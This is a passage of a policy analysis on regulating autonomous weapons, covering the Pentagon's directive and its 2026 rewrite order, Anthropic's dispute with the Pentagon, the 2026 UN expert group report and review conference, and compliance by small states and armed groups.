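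This is a good answer to the charge that nobody would be accountable, but it doesn't show that planners may leave the analysis to the weapon. If the law requires a planner to verify a target, someone who launches a weapon without knowing what it will hit may have failed to do so. Jensen also quotes a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that a system can learn proportionality, because learning requires precise labels and the law's terms are vague, perhaps by design. Jensen replies that such limitations are not an insurmountable legal obstacle, which may be true. But judging weapons only by their results requires evidence about results, and before a weapon's first use that evidence comes from tests its owner runs.

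The dispute is sometimes mostly about wording. Britain speaks of "control", but in 2019 it told the expert group that control comes from many safeguards combined over a weapon's life, from development to use. That is close to what Washington means by judgement. Horowitz and Scharre identify a substantive difference between people who use "meaningful human control" as a guide to building weapons that can comply with existing law and those who want it as a new legal principle alongside distinction and proportionality. The directive fits the first view, as does the standard that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2015. This is unsurprising, since Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office responsible for revising it.

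If Jensen is right, the directive requires human judgement even though the law does not. The Pentagon could then delete the phrase without breaking the law as it understands it.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

In February 2023, weeks after revising the directive, the United States proposed similar commitments to other governments. The final text of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy followed in November. It is not legally binding, covers all military uses of AI and bans no weapon. States that endorse it agree to conduct legal reviews, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train personnel, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. The February draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text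 left this out.

By late 2024 nearly sixty states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China, Russia and India had not. The declaration therefore helps allies work in similar ways but does not restrain the forces that worry the Pentagon most. No body monitors compliance, so each government decides whether it has complied. When President Trump issued a new policy on military AI in June 2026, the published text did not mention the declaration.

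### Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons

In early 2026 Anthropic, an AI company whose Claude models the Pentagon was using, tried to hold the department to a stricter limit than the directive's. It refused to allow the models in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that countries might need such weapons one day. Pentagon officials said they planned neither use, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the armed forces might carry out. On 9 January the department had ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In February and March it acted against Anthropic, designating it a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

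The disagreement over weapons was about who should judge their reliability. Both sides accepted that reliability mattered, since the directive already forbids the department to field an autonomous weapon until testing has given "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected. They also lacked a common vocabulary. "Fully autonomous" is not a category in the directive, which counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) connects the dispute with these definitions and recommends updating them.

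The Pentagon had a reasonable case, because voters can replace a government but not a company's directors, and a commander can't plan an operation around software that its supplier might withdraw midway. But if lawfulness is the only limit, the government's own reading of the law determines how much human control there will be, and on Ney's reading the law requires no particular amount. Anthropic's refusal was a weak outside check, because it would restrain the Pentagon only until a competitor offered a comparable model without the condition.

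President Trump then made the government's position general policy by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) presents the memorandum as a response to the dispute.

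### An order to rewrite the directive

The 2023 text was still in force when the president signed the memorandum. The memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update that text within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The new version has to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of faster adoption. The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them, but its published text does not mention human judgement over the use of force. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the update could radically change the American approach.

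It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans in December for a headquarters that should begin operating by October 2027, and mentions no new directive. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. A procedure in which three of the department's most senior officials review each new autonomous weapon twice would be an obvious target for anyone trying to speed up production.

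In a letter of 12 June, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego objected to the hurry and asked what the department was doing to protect American troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgement (Gallego, 2026). He argued that accidents could lead host countries to close their bases to American forces, which would give enemies a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing accidents. This argument appeals to military self-interest and does not depend on any view about what IHL requires.

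If Congress wrote rules on human judgement into law, a president could no longer remove them by memorandum. In June the Senate's armed services committee approved a defence bill with rules that emphasise human judgement and responsibility, although Liang reports that it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep lethal force under human authority.

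### The case for a national rule and the case against it

The directive names the officials who must approve a weapon, specifies what they must verify, and sets requirements for testing and controls that designers can work from. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" have nothing comparable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some American defence leaders have said they may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do. The directive would allow this without any change, so the United States could keep up with its rivals. Armed forces also have their own reasons to obey such a rule. Horowitz and Scharre observe that militaries generally do not want weapons they cannot control, though they add that the wish for an advantage could lead some to accept more risk.

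The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is much weaker than the procedures around it. It appeared in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the 2023 revision kept it unchanged. Neither version explains what "appropriate levels" are, as both Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association complained. Some flexibility is sensible, but the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate, and no court or inspector can overrule it. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the rule does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or border control and the police.

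Because the United States can rewrite its directive alone, other states are also unlikely to show restraint in return, even if American officials apply it scrupulously. Chinese planners cannot know whether the Pentagon has reviewed a weapon or waived the review, and a 90-day order can change the criteria. A treaty could offer more assurance, but in November 2026 the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate one.

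The Pentagon could make its standard more credible without a treaty by publishing how many weapons it reviews, rejects and exempts by waiver each year. These totals would show whether the review ever blocks a weapon and whether waivers for "urgent military need" are still the exception or have become routine, while revealing little about any particular weapon.

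## The United Nations text of 2026 and the decision on its legal force

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive alone, but any of the 128 parties to the Weapons Convention can block a joint text. The convention's expert group still adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026 that requires "control and human judgement" over autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, China and Israel did not block it. The report is not a treaty, and the states that wanted strict rules gave up several clauses in the last week to get it adopted. In November the parties postponed deciding whether the resulting rules will be binding.

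### The control requirement up to July 2026

The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" of possible rules and revised it as governments commented.

The strictest way to write a control requirement is to prohibit any use of an autonomous weapon without enough human control. A commander who sends out a Harpy with too little control breaks this rule at launch, even if the aircraft then hits only an enemy radar. Such a prohibition is close to the judgement reading of IHL.

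The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was milder. Under it, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law, and states "should ensure" it through a list of measures. This made control a means to lawful results, which suits the effects reading better. "Should" was also weak, because diplomats use it for recommendations. The same draft used "must" for the duty to hold individuals accountable and "shall" for the duty not to acquire weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

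The December draft listed five measures:

- A person in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible for the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in the field.
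- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and against "military objects".

Most of this resembles the ICRC's proposal, but the limit on targets is looser. An earlier version of the rolling text had confined autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars. IHL does not define "military objects", and a government could take the phrase to include a requisitioned truck or a bus full of soldiers. The ICRC wants to exclude such targets because their legal status can change between launch and strike. The draft also left out the ICRC's condition that no civilians be present.

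In January 2026 the chair took observers through further changes in an online meeting. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) described the mood. The draft final report followed on 7 July. Its paragraph 36 contained what the ICRC (2026) called a requirement for "human judgement and control", with four measures as practical guidance. The measures contained no figures, so each force could still decide how large an area or how long a flight was acceptable.

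### Why the order of the words mattered

During the final session, which began on 31 August, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Delegations argued about this for hours, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. The word "human" naturally covers both nouns in the original phrase, but may cover only "judgement" in the new one.

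Pakistan had explained the difference between judgement and control a year earlier, according to the South Korean magazine 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) ("AI weapons with a lower threshold for 'human control': a disaster?"). Judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful or whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Control is the power to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. An officer who sends a drone to hunt for military trucks uses judgement to decide that trucks on a certain road are lawful targets. The officer has control if somebody can call the drone off when a bus appears. If only the judgement has to be human, a program that breaks off the attack by itself might count as control.

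Portugal and Pakistan therefore defended the old wording, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to attach "human" to both words. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a force within the law, but that the judgement has to stay human. Israel disliked the old phrase because some readers might think it required people to control the weapon continuously. It argued that people can exercise their judgement by designing the system, setting limits, planning the mission and deciding whether to activate the weapon. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

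One proposed edit, apparently Ireland's, would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could usefully intervene in an air defence engagement that lasts seconds. Singapore had a good point that the requirement would suit some weapons poorly. The edit would also have ruled out a drone that searches for trucks after losing its radio link.

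The ICRC took a more limited position. It told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. They can do much of this before launch, by choosing the area, the time and the targets. The ICRC's position is therefore closer to the American view than the rival slogans of "control" and "judgement" suggest.

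States still disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. Bangladesh complained that wording such as "can limit" made essential safeguards optional. The ICRC said that all the measures were necessary and already a minimum, because they set no maximum area or duration that a state could ask to relax. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or think that states had to take all of them together. This disagreement probably matters more than the order of the words, because a force that may choose among the measures could fit a weapon with a self-destruct device and then let it operate over an entire province.

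The adopted control requirement may be firmer than the December draft in one respect. On 4 September Turkey listed the paragraphs in which the text used "must", and the numbering of the last drafts suggests that the control requirement was among them. On paper, "must" is stronger than the December draft's "is needed", although Turkey then gave "must" a narrow meaning.

### What states cut

The Dutch foreign minister announced on 5 September that 128 states had reached consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public. It was published on 14 September, and 한겨레21 compared it with the chair's draft of 5 June and found that many safeguards were missing.

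| Clause in the June draft | What it was for | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects | To keep unpredictable weapons out of use | Absent |
| No manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that nobody could use lawfully | To reach makers and exporters as well as users | Absent |
| Operation that people can predict, rely on, trace and explain | To let users foresee errors and investigators reconstruct them | Absent, though people must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
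| A limit on the number of engagements | To stop one launch decision from covering many attacks | Absent |
| A fresh review after changes to targeting functions | To catch software updates that alter what the weapon attacks | Absent |
| No substantial change to targets or mission parameters without a person | To stop the weapon from rewriting its orders | Absent according to 한겨레21, but Turkey still referred to such a clause hours before adoption |

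The table omits the limit to military objectives by nature because the rolling text no longer included it by December 2025. The ICRC asked the group in September to restore this limit and the one on the number of engagements, but the group restored neither.

The most surprising cut is the clause on anticipating and limiting effects, since its supporters thought it only repeated existing law. Israel wanted to keep "limit" and drop "anticipate". It argued that IHL requires a reasonable assessment of the expected harm, based on the information available before an attack, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States considered the clause redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria answered that the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing obligations.

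The treaties partly supported Israel's position. The 1977 treaty on the conduct of war prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and it refers to "expected" civilian harm without separately requiring that effects be foreseeable. But a commander who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do cannot estimate the expected harm either. The American argument could also support keeping the clause, because a redundant clause would have placed no new obligation on the United States. Deleting it from a non-binding report does not change the law, but a government that wants to use an unpredictable weapon could now point out that states considered a specific prohibition and left it out.

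The argument over predictability and explanation was partly about vocabulary. Russia, India and Israel said terms such as "traceability" were unclear. The next day, a University of Nottingham representative offered definitions, describing traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey said absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it, and Italy defended traceability and explanation as ways to prevent unintended attacks.

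The unclear terms were a poor reason to drop the idea, because definitions could have settled that dispute. The loss matters for compliance. After the attack in Zaporizhzhia, investigators only learned what the drone was built to recognise because its computer was not encrypted. A duty to keep records would at least require a force to be able to reconstruct such a strike for its own inquiry. The head of PEACEMOMO, a Korean peace group that watched the talks in Geneva, told 한겨레21 that the cut weakened the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

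In another United Nations transcript, from 3 September, the chair explained why he had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. He therefore deleted the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted this, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to address the risk that such weapons are transferred or diverted.

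States also narrowed the law that the use of a weapon must comply with. Earlier drafts had referred to international law in general, "in particular IHL". Panama and Bangladesh liked this wording because other rules, such as human rights law, can also apply in war. Israel feared that it would add obligations from outside the law of war. The final wording follows the Convention's preamble and refers to international law applicable in armed conflict. It therefore offers little support for a broad treaty that would also cover the police.

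The timing of the cuts shows how consensus favours states that want less. When the chair presented his draft on 3 September, Switzerland called it a minimum and warned that further dilution could endanger the whole package. That draft still contained the disputed language on predictability and explanation, though the chair had amended it. The report adopted the following night omitted that language, and Switzerland joined the consensus anyway. A government content with no text can hold out until the last evening against governments that have worked for one for three years and find it very hard to walk away.

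### An agreed description of the weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report describes an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in, and can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". Sari quotes and analyses the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The chair called this a working characterisation, and states remain free to change it.

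The text's wording on loss of life seems to exclude weapons that only destroy equipment, but a sub-paragraph includes them. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, the chair recorded shortly before adoption that the group understood the two provisions together to cover any system with the listed capabilities, whatever its designers meant it to do.

The chair also explained that a weapon falls outside the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target, or a specific group of targets such as a formation they have identified. Naming a category is not enough, so the description covers a drone sent to look for trucks but not one that a pilot has locked onto a particular truck. The American directive makes almost the same distinction. Agreement on this distinction is one of the more useful results of the talks, because governments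 can no longer easily present a weapon that searches for targets as one whose operator has picked the target.

But some weapons are hard to classify. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon to be "functionally integrated", and Sari takes this to mean that the weapon could not work without them. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not meet that requirement, because the battery can fire without it. The newer wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network where one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere checks it and any of several launchers fires, the parts involved may change from one attack to the next. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination of parts is the weapon.

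The word "capable" widens the description further. Equipment that is not a weapon might count as part of one just because it could feed information into an autonomous attack, and might then need a legal review. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended it. The chair maintained that the new words meant the same as the old ones and only avoided terms that delegations understood differently. If delegations still understand the underlying idea differently, the change has postponed their disagreement.

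States also disagreed about how much a person must decide besides the target. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Norway wanted the exemption to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. Israel held that whoever picks the target has already made the critical judgement. China pointed out that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that their users cannot know the moment of the strike. Singapore argued that no commander can determine the weather or what an enemy will do. Norway's concern was still reasonable, because an officer may correctly pick out an army truck that the weapon reaches an hour later, when the truck is parked beside a school.

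### How governments read the report

Turkey formally stated its interpretation of the report before its adoption without a vote. It regards the report as a technical reference that creates no new obligations. It said that every "must" refers to duties that a state already has, which differ between states because some, including Turkey, have not joined the 1977 treaty. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct control at every phase. It also opposed using the report as a step towards a binding instrument.

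Russia's reading leaves even more to each government. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at the preparatory meeting for the review conference the following week, Russia called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with IHL but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. On this reading, a Russian commander who programs a drone to attack something at a petrol station could call the programming a form of control, and no other state would be entitled to disagree.

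Austria told the same meeting that the result was well below its expectations. It blamed a few delegations for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute to a text that had taken three years. Yet it considered the agreed elements a solid basis for a treaty and asked for a mandate to negotiate one, arguing that further discussion without a clear aim would not settle anything. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, though it thought the text understated the progress made. Britain and China welcomed the report, and Britain called it a significant milestone.

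These governments were able to adopt the same text because it leaves open whether the control requirement should lead to new law. Austria and Turkey agree on the wording of the requirement but disagree on whether new law should follow, which was the question for November.

### The review conference

The expert group had recommended that the review conference endorse its text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. A cross-regional group of seven states wanted a new protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. JURIST lists the seven as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Løvold reports that they asked for twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the committee on the subject, offered a slower timetable of fifteen days in each of the next two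 years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections, repeated that existing IHL was enough, and cited a 2024 paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Al-Monitor (2026) had already reported in March that both governments opposed binding instruments because they thought existing law sufficed.

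The conference ended on 21 November, a day late. It gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft "an international instrument". States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The majority got the two years in Schialer's proposal but not the commitment to a protocol.

Leaving the legal force open affects the bargaining over content. A government that expects a voluntary text may accept strict wording because it can depart from it later with few consequences. If the majority then asks to make the text binding, that government can demand softer wording first. Supporters of a treaty could therefore have to choose in 2028 between a strict voluntary text and a weak binding one. But some governments may find while drafting that they can accept rules they would have refused to negotiate as a treaty.

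Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate diluted and objected that it would delay prohibitions on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Ziegler (2026) summed up the outcome in the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

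### How large the majority is

Support for a treaty had grown quickly over the previous year. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 states held this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the Convention's 128 parties among them.

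The campaign's later count of 98 states is less demanding. JURIST describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, and a government open to negotiations may still dislike the result. The loosest measure of support is the General Assembly resolution that 163 states supported in committee on 29 October. Since the Convention has 128 parties, at least 35 of those votes came from states outside it, which had no say in the decision at the review conference.

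So the evidence for a majority is good, but its size depends on the commitment involved.

### A floor or a restatement

The best argument for the September report is that it commits the military powers, politically if not legally, to more than they had accepted before. The guiding principles of 2019 mentioned only human responsibility, and the new text adds control and human judgement. A government that joined the consensus would find it awkward to argue later that it may lawfully use a weapon about which no person made any judgement.

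That would be a problem for a defender of the pure effects reading, but for few armed forces today, since even the crew that launches a Harpy on a nine-hour flight has chosen the area and the type of radar. If their government thinks the mission is lawful under IHL, it can also say that the crew exercised the judgement IHL requires. The report sets no maximum area, duration or number of strikes that a critic could use to prove the government wrong.

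The case for calling the report a restatement is therefore stronger when judged by what it requires now. Turkey and Russia explicitly read it that way, and states removed or left flexible the clauses most likely to constrain a specific weapon. The report's depth, as Downs and colleagues use the term for treaties, looks close to zero, so its wide acceptance is weak evidence of success.

Its supporters can still hope that the next negotiations will treat it as a minimum, so that states start from human judgement and argue about what to add. But at the September session, a few delegations removed the clause on anticipating and limiting effects within days, though it had also seemed settled for years. Another consensus text can lose its agreed parts in the same way, unless enough states are prepared to go on without those delegations.

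### Routes around a veto

Under Article 8 of the Weapons Convention, any party can propose a new protocol at any time. If a majority of the parties agrees, the United Nations Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, must convene a conference on it, open to all states. Stop Killer Robots named a proposal under the Convention's articles as an option if consensus failed. The Convention has 128 parties, so a majority is 65. The 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate would be enough if no more than one backed out when the United States and Russia objected.

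This route guarantees a conference but probably not a protocol. The Convention requires states to adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the Convention itself, which was by consensus in 1980. The United States or Russia could therefore still block adoption of the text.

It is less obvious why a state would block a protocol that it could simply decline to join. Turkey's statement suggests one reason. Turkey was careful to deny that the September wording reflected customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. A government may fear that a protocol will be used as evidence of such law, or that allies and the public will judge its weapons by the new standard. If so, opponents expect a treaty to influence them even if they don't join, which is one of the effects its supporters are counting on.

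The General Assembly offers a way around the veto because it decides by vote. It could open negotiations under its own rules or adopt a text drafted elsewhere, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty at a United Nations conference, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained. The United States voted in favour and later signed the treaty, but never ratified it. For autonomous weapons, the opposition includes two of the largest military powers from the start, so a similar vote would be more likely to produce a treaty than to persuade them to join it.

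This route is harder than the 163 votes in October suggest. Many governments will support a resolution that keeps a subject on the agenda but hesitate to start negotiations that their most powerful ally opposes. States outside the Convention could take part in an Assembly process on equal terms, and the vote shows that they would add to the majority.

Finally, willing governments could hold their own conference outside the United Nations and invite anyone who accepted its aim. States did this for cluster munitions and for anti-personnel mines, which they banned without the largest military powers. The organisers can decide in advance how demanding the text will be, so they need not trade away clauses at the end of negotiations. For autonomous weapons, they could restore the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature and the ban on weapons aimed at people.

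If the United States, Russia and China stayed out of a treaty negotiated outside the Convention, its strict rule would not bind the forces that are likely to own the most capable weapons. If negotiations stay in the Convention, another two years of drafting may end with a voluntary text while armies buy weapons that a treaty would have restricted.

The majority can draft in Geneva until 2028 while preparing to take the result elsewhere if one or two governments refuse to make it binding. The threat to leave could help the majority even if it stays. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said that discussing the subject in any other forum would be counterproductive, so it apparently prefers a forum where it can block agreement. Russia may be willing to make concessions to keep the talks in Geneva, but only if it believes that the majority would otherwise leave.

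## Small states and armed groups: who is able to comply

Armies without test ranges or lawyers who review weapons will have to apply any text that states agree on by 2028, and armed groups that had no part in writing it may have to as well. These forces could limit where a weapon flies about as easily as the US military could, but they may be unable to show that its software works.

### Buying a weapon that nobody at home can inspect

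Article 36 of the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war has required states to review new weapons for almost fifty years, so their record is a fair guide to what they can manage. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, repeats a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, found at least twenty, compared with nine that had confirmed to the ICRC by 2006 that they conducted them. Two of the twenty, the United States and Israel, never joined the treaty, so the other 18 make up about one in ten of its 174 parties. The twenty include Argentina and Mexico but no African state.

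The true number may be higher, because states often keep their reviews secret. Poverty does not fully explain the shortfall. India, China and Brazil all have plenty of lawyers and engineers, but Jevglevskaja notes that India has been sceptical of such reviews in general, and that China and Brazil have been sceptical of their value for autonomous weapons.

The legal part of a review can be cheap. Buchan explains that Article 36 does not require a permanent committee, and that a single defence official, or even a commander with a legal adviser, can do the work. The expense comes from the evidence. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, the source of the 2019 estimate, points out that reviews become more complex and expensive as weapons become more sophisticated.

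Software that learns from examples is especially hard to review. Its makers often cannot explain why it behaves as it does, so Buchan warns that a good record of telling soldiers from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". The software may also act unpredictably in surroundings unlike those in its training data. Buchan expects technical experts to satisfy reviewers on these points, but a state that imports a sealed weapon may have no experts who have seen inside it.

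Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, expects most states to buy or license advanced military AI instead of developing it, and advises them to check who controls the updates and who has access to the data. Suppliers have reasons to keep their software secret. In September 2026 Turkey, which exports armed drones, told the expert group that nothing in its report should require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Yet the same report requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. A buyer without the code or the data has to learn these from the supplier or from its own tests.

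Goussac and Boulanin (2026) conclude in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that a state cannot rely on a supplier's assurances alone and needs its own technical staff or a trusted outside evaluator. They also warn that existing test methods are far from comprehensive and use a lot of resources.

To be 95 per cent confident that a drone's software mistakes fewer than one civilian truck in a hundred for a military one, a buyer needs about 300 trials without a mistake. Software that errs exactly once in a hundred times would still pass that test about one time in twenty. The ICRC notes that the July 2026 draft called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", so snow, dust and dusk might each need 300 trials. If every trial used up a drone, at a hypothetical price of 5,000 dollars each, one set would cost 1.5 million dollars. Flying one drone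 repeatedly over parked trucks, with the warhead removed, would be far cheaper but would not test the final dive. The buyer would have to repeat the trials after a major software update.

Jevglevskaja thinks many states may rely on other states' reviews. That saves money, but a buyer may not be able to read a secret review, and the reviewing state checks the weapon against its own treaty obligations, which may differ from the buyer's. The reviewing state may also have tested the software on European army trucks, while in the buyer's country soldiers and farmers drive the same model of lorry. The exporter may not have reviewed the weapon at all. *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* finds no explicit legal duty either to review weapons that a state intends only to transfer or to give the recipients technical training. The paragraph on transfers that the chair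 deleted in September 2026 would have filled part of this gap.

Buyers can demand more in the contract, such as the right to audit the software and see test records. Argüello suggests that states develop model clauses for this purpose. A small country has little bargaining power alone, but ten countries insisting on the same clause might get it. Small countries could also share a test centre. In November 2025, Britain's defence ministry began a trial of a common platform that evaluates AI models against military benchmarks, and a regional organisation could build something similar with outside money. So far cooperation has been more modest. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes a meeting in Geneva where government experts explained their national review practices. Such meetings help lawyers, but a country that has never tested a weapon needs data and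 engineers more than another government's procedures.

A poor state can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan writes that reviewers who lack convincing evidence may have to restrict a weapon to defensive use or to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. A ministry that could not test an imported drone could therefore limit its use to an uninhabited stretch of border.

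### The law that binds armed groups

Armed groups cannot join the Geneva Conventions or the Weapons Convention. Treaties bind them anyway, and the usual explanation is that a government accepts a treaty on behalf of everyone in its territory. Rebels who deny that the government represents them may not accept this, but without a rule like it the law would bind only one side of a civil war.

Common Article 3, which is identical in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, applies to "each Party" to a civil war. It requires humane treatment of people who are not fighting or have stopped, and forbids murdering them, torturing them or taking them hostage. It has no rules on choosing weapons or planning attacks.

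Additional Protocol II of 1977 goes further and forbids attacks on civilians, but it covers fewer wars. It applies only if the armed group is fighting government forces, has a responsible command, and controls enough territory to carry out sustained operations and apply the Protocol. It does not cover a war against a group that hides in government territory, or a war between two militias.

The ICRC's study of customary law found that the main rules on attacks, including distinction, proportionality and precautions, also apply in civil wars. A rebel commander who sends out a drone therefore has much the same basic duties towards civilians as a general does. But customary law contains no rule about how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.

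A protocol to the Weapons Convention could set rules on autonomous weapons that bind armed groups. The Convention at first applied mainly to wars between states. In December 2001 the parties agreed an amendment that extends it to civil wars and obliges each side to respect its prohibitions and restrictions. The amendment applies only in countries that have accepted it, and later protocols may set their own scope. The diplomats who draft rules on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 will therefore have to decide whether those rules cover armed groups.

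The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 leaves unclear how far its rules apply to armed groups. It mentions parties to armed conflict when it covers limits on their choice of weapons, obligations under IHL, and accountability. The bans on indiscriminate weapons, on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and on attacks against civilians name nobody, so they can apply to any user. The same is true of the sentence that calls for human judgement and control. But only "States" are to provide that control through limits on area, time and targets, and only states have duties of review, testing, training and incident investigation. An armed group would therefore know that it needed human control, but would find no measures addressed to it for achieving that control.

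### What armed groups have done with drones

Armed groups have used drones in war for about a decade. *Assess Autonomous Weapons* (2024) reports that in 2016 Islamic State fighters in Mosul used them to coordinate car bomb and mortar attacks on Iraqi forces. The fighters also dropped small explosives from commercial quadcopters. The Houthis in Yemen have since sent explosive drones over long distances, and resistance forces in Myanmar drop bombs from modified commercial drones.

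None of these attacks requires an autonomous weapon, because a pilot steers the quadcopter and a person chooses the coordinates for a long-range drone.

Warnings about armed groups using autonomous weapons are predictions. *Assess Autonomous Weapons* predicts that forces without access to advanced Western equipment may seek more autonomy to offset an enemy's superior ability to find and strike targets. The ICRC told governments in August 2026 that armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons aimed at people. It based this warning on experience with other weapons and did not cite a case of an armed group using an autonomous one.

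The fear is still reasonable. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia ran on a cheap commercial computer, and a rebel pilot who faces jamming has the same reason as a Ukrainian pilot to let software finish the attack. Armed groups may have done this without outsiders noticing, because few experts will get to examine a drone that crashed into an army convoy in a remote civil war.

### Should weaker forces have lighter duties?

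In 2011 the *International Review of the Red Cross* published a debate on whether an armed group should have the same legal duties as the army it is fighting. The arguments apply directly to duties that only a well-equipped force can meet, although the participants did not discuss autonomous weapons. The editors cautioned that the two main debaters had simplified their positions. One of them, Marco Sassòli, has also argued that planners may set a weapon's parameters far from the attack.

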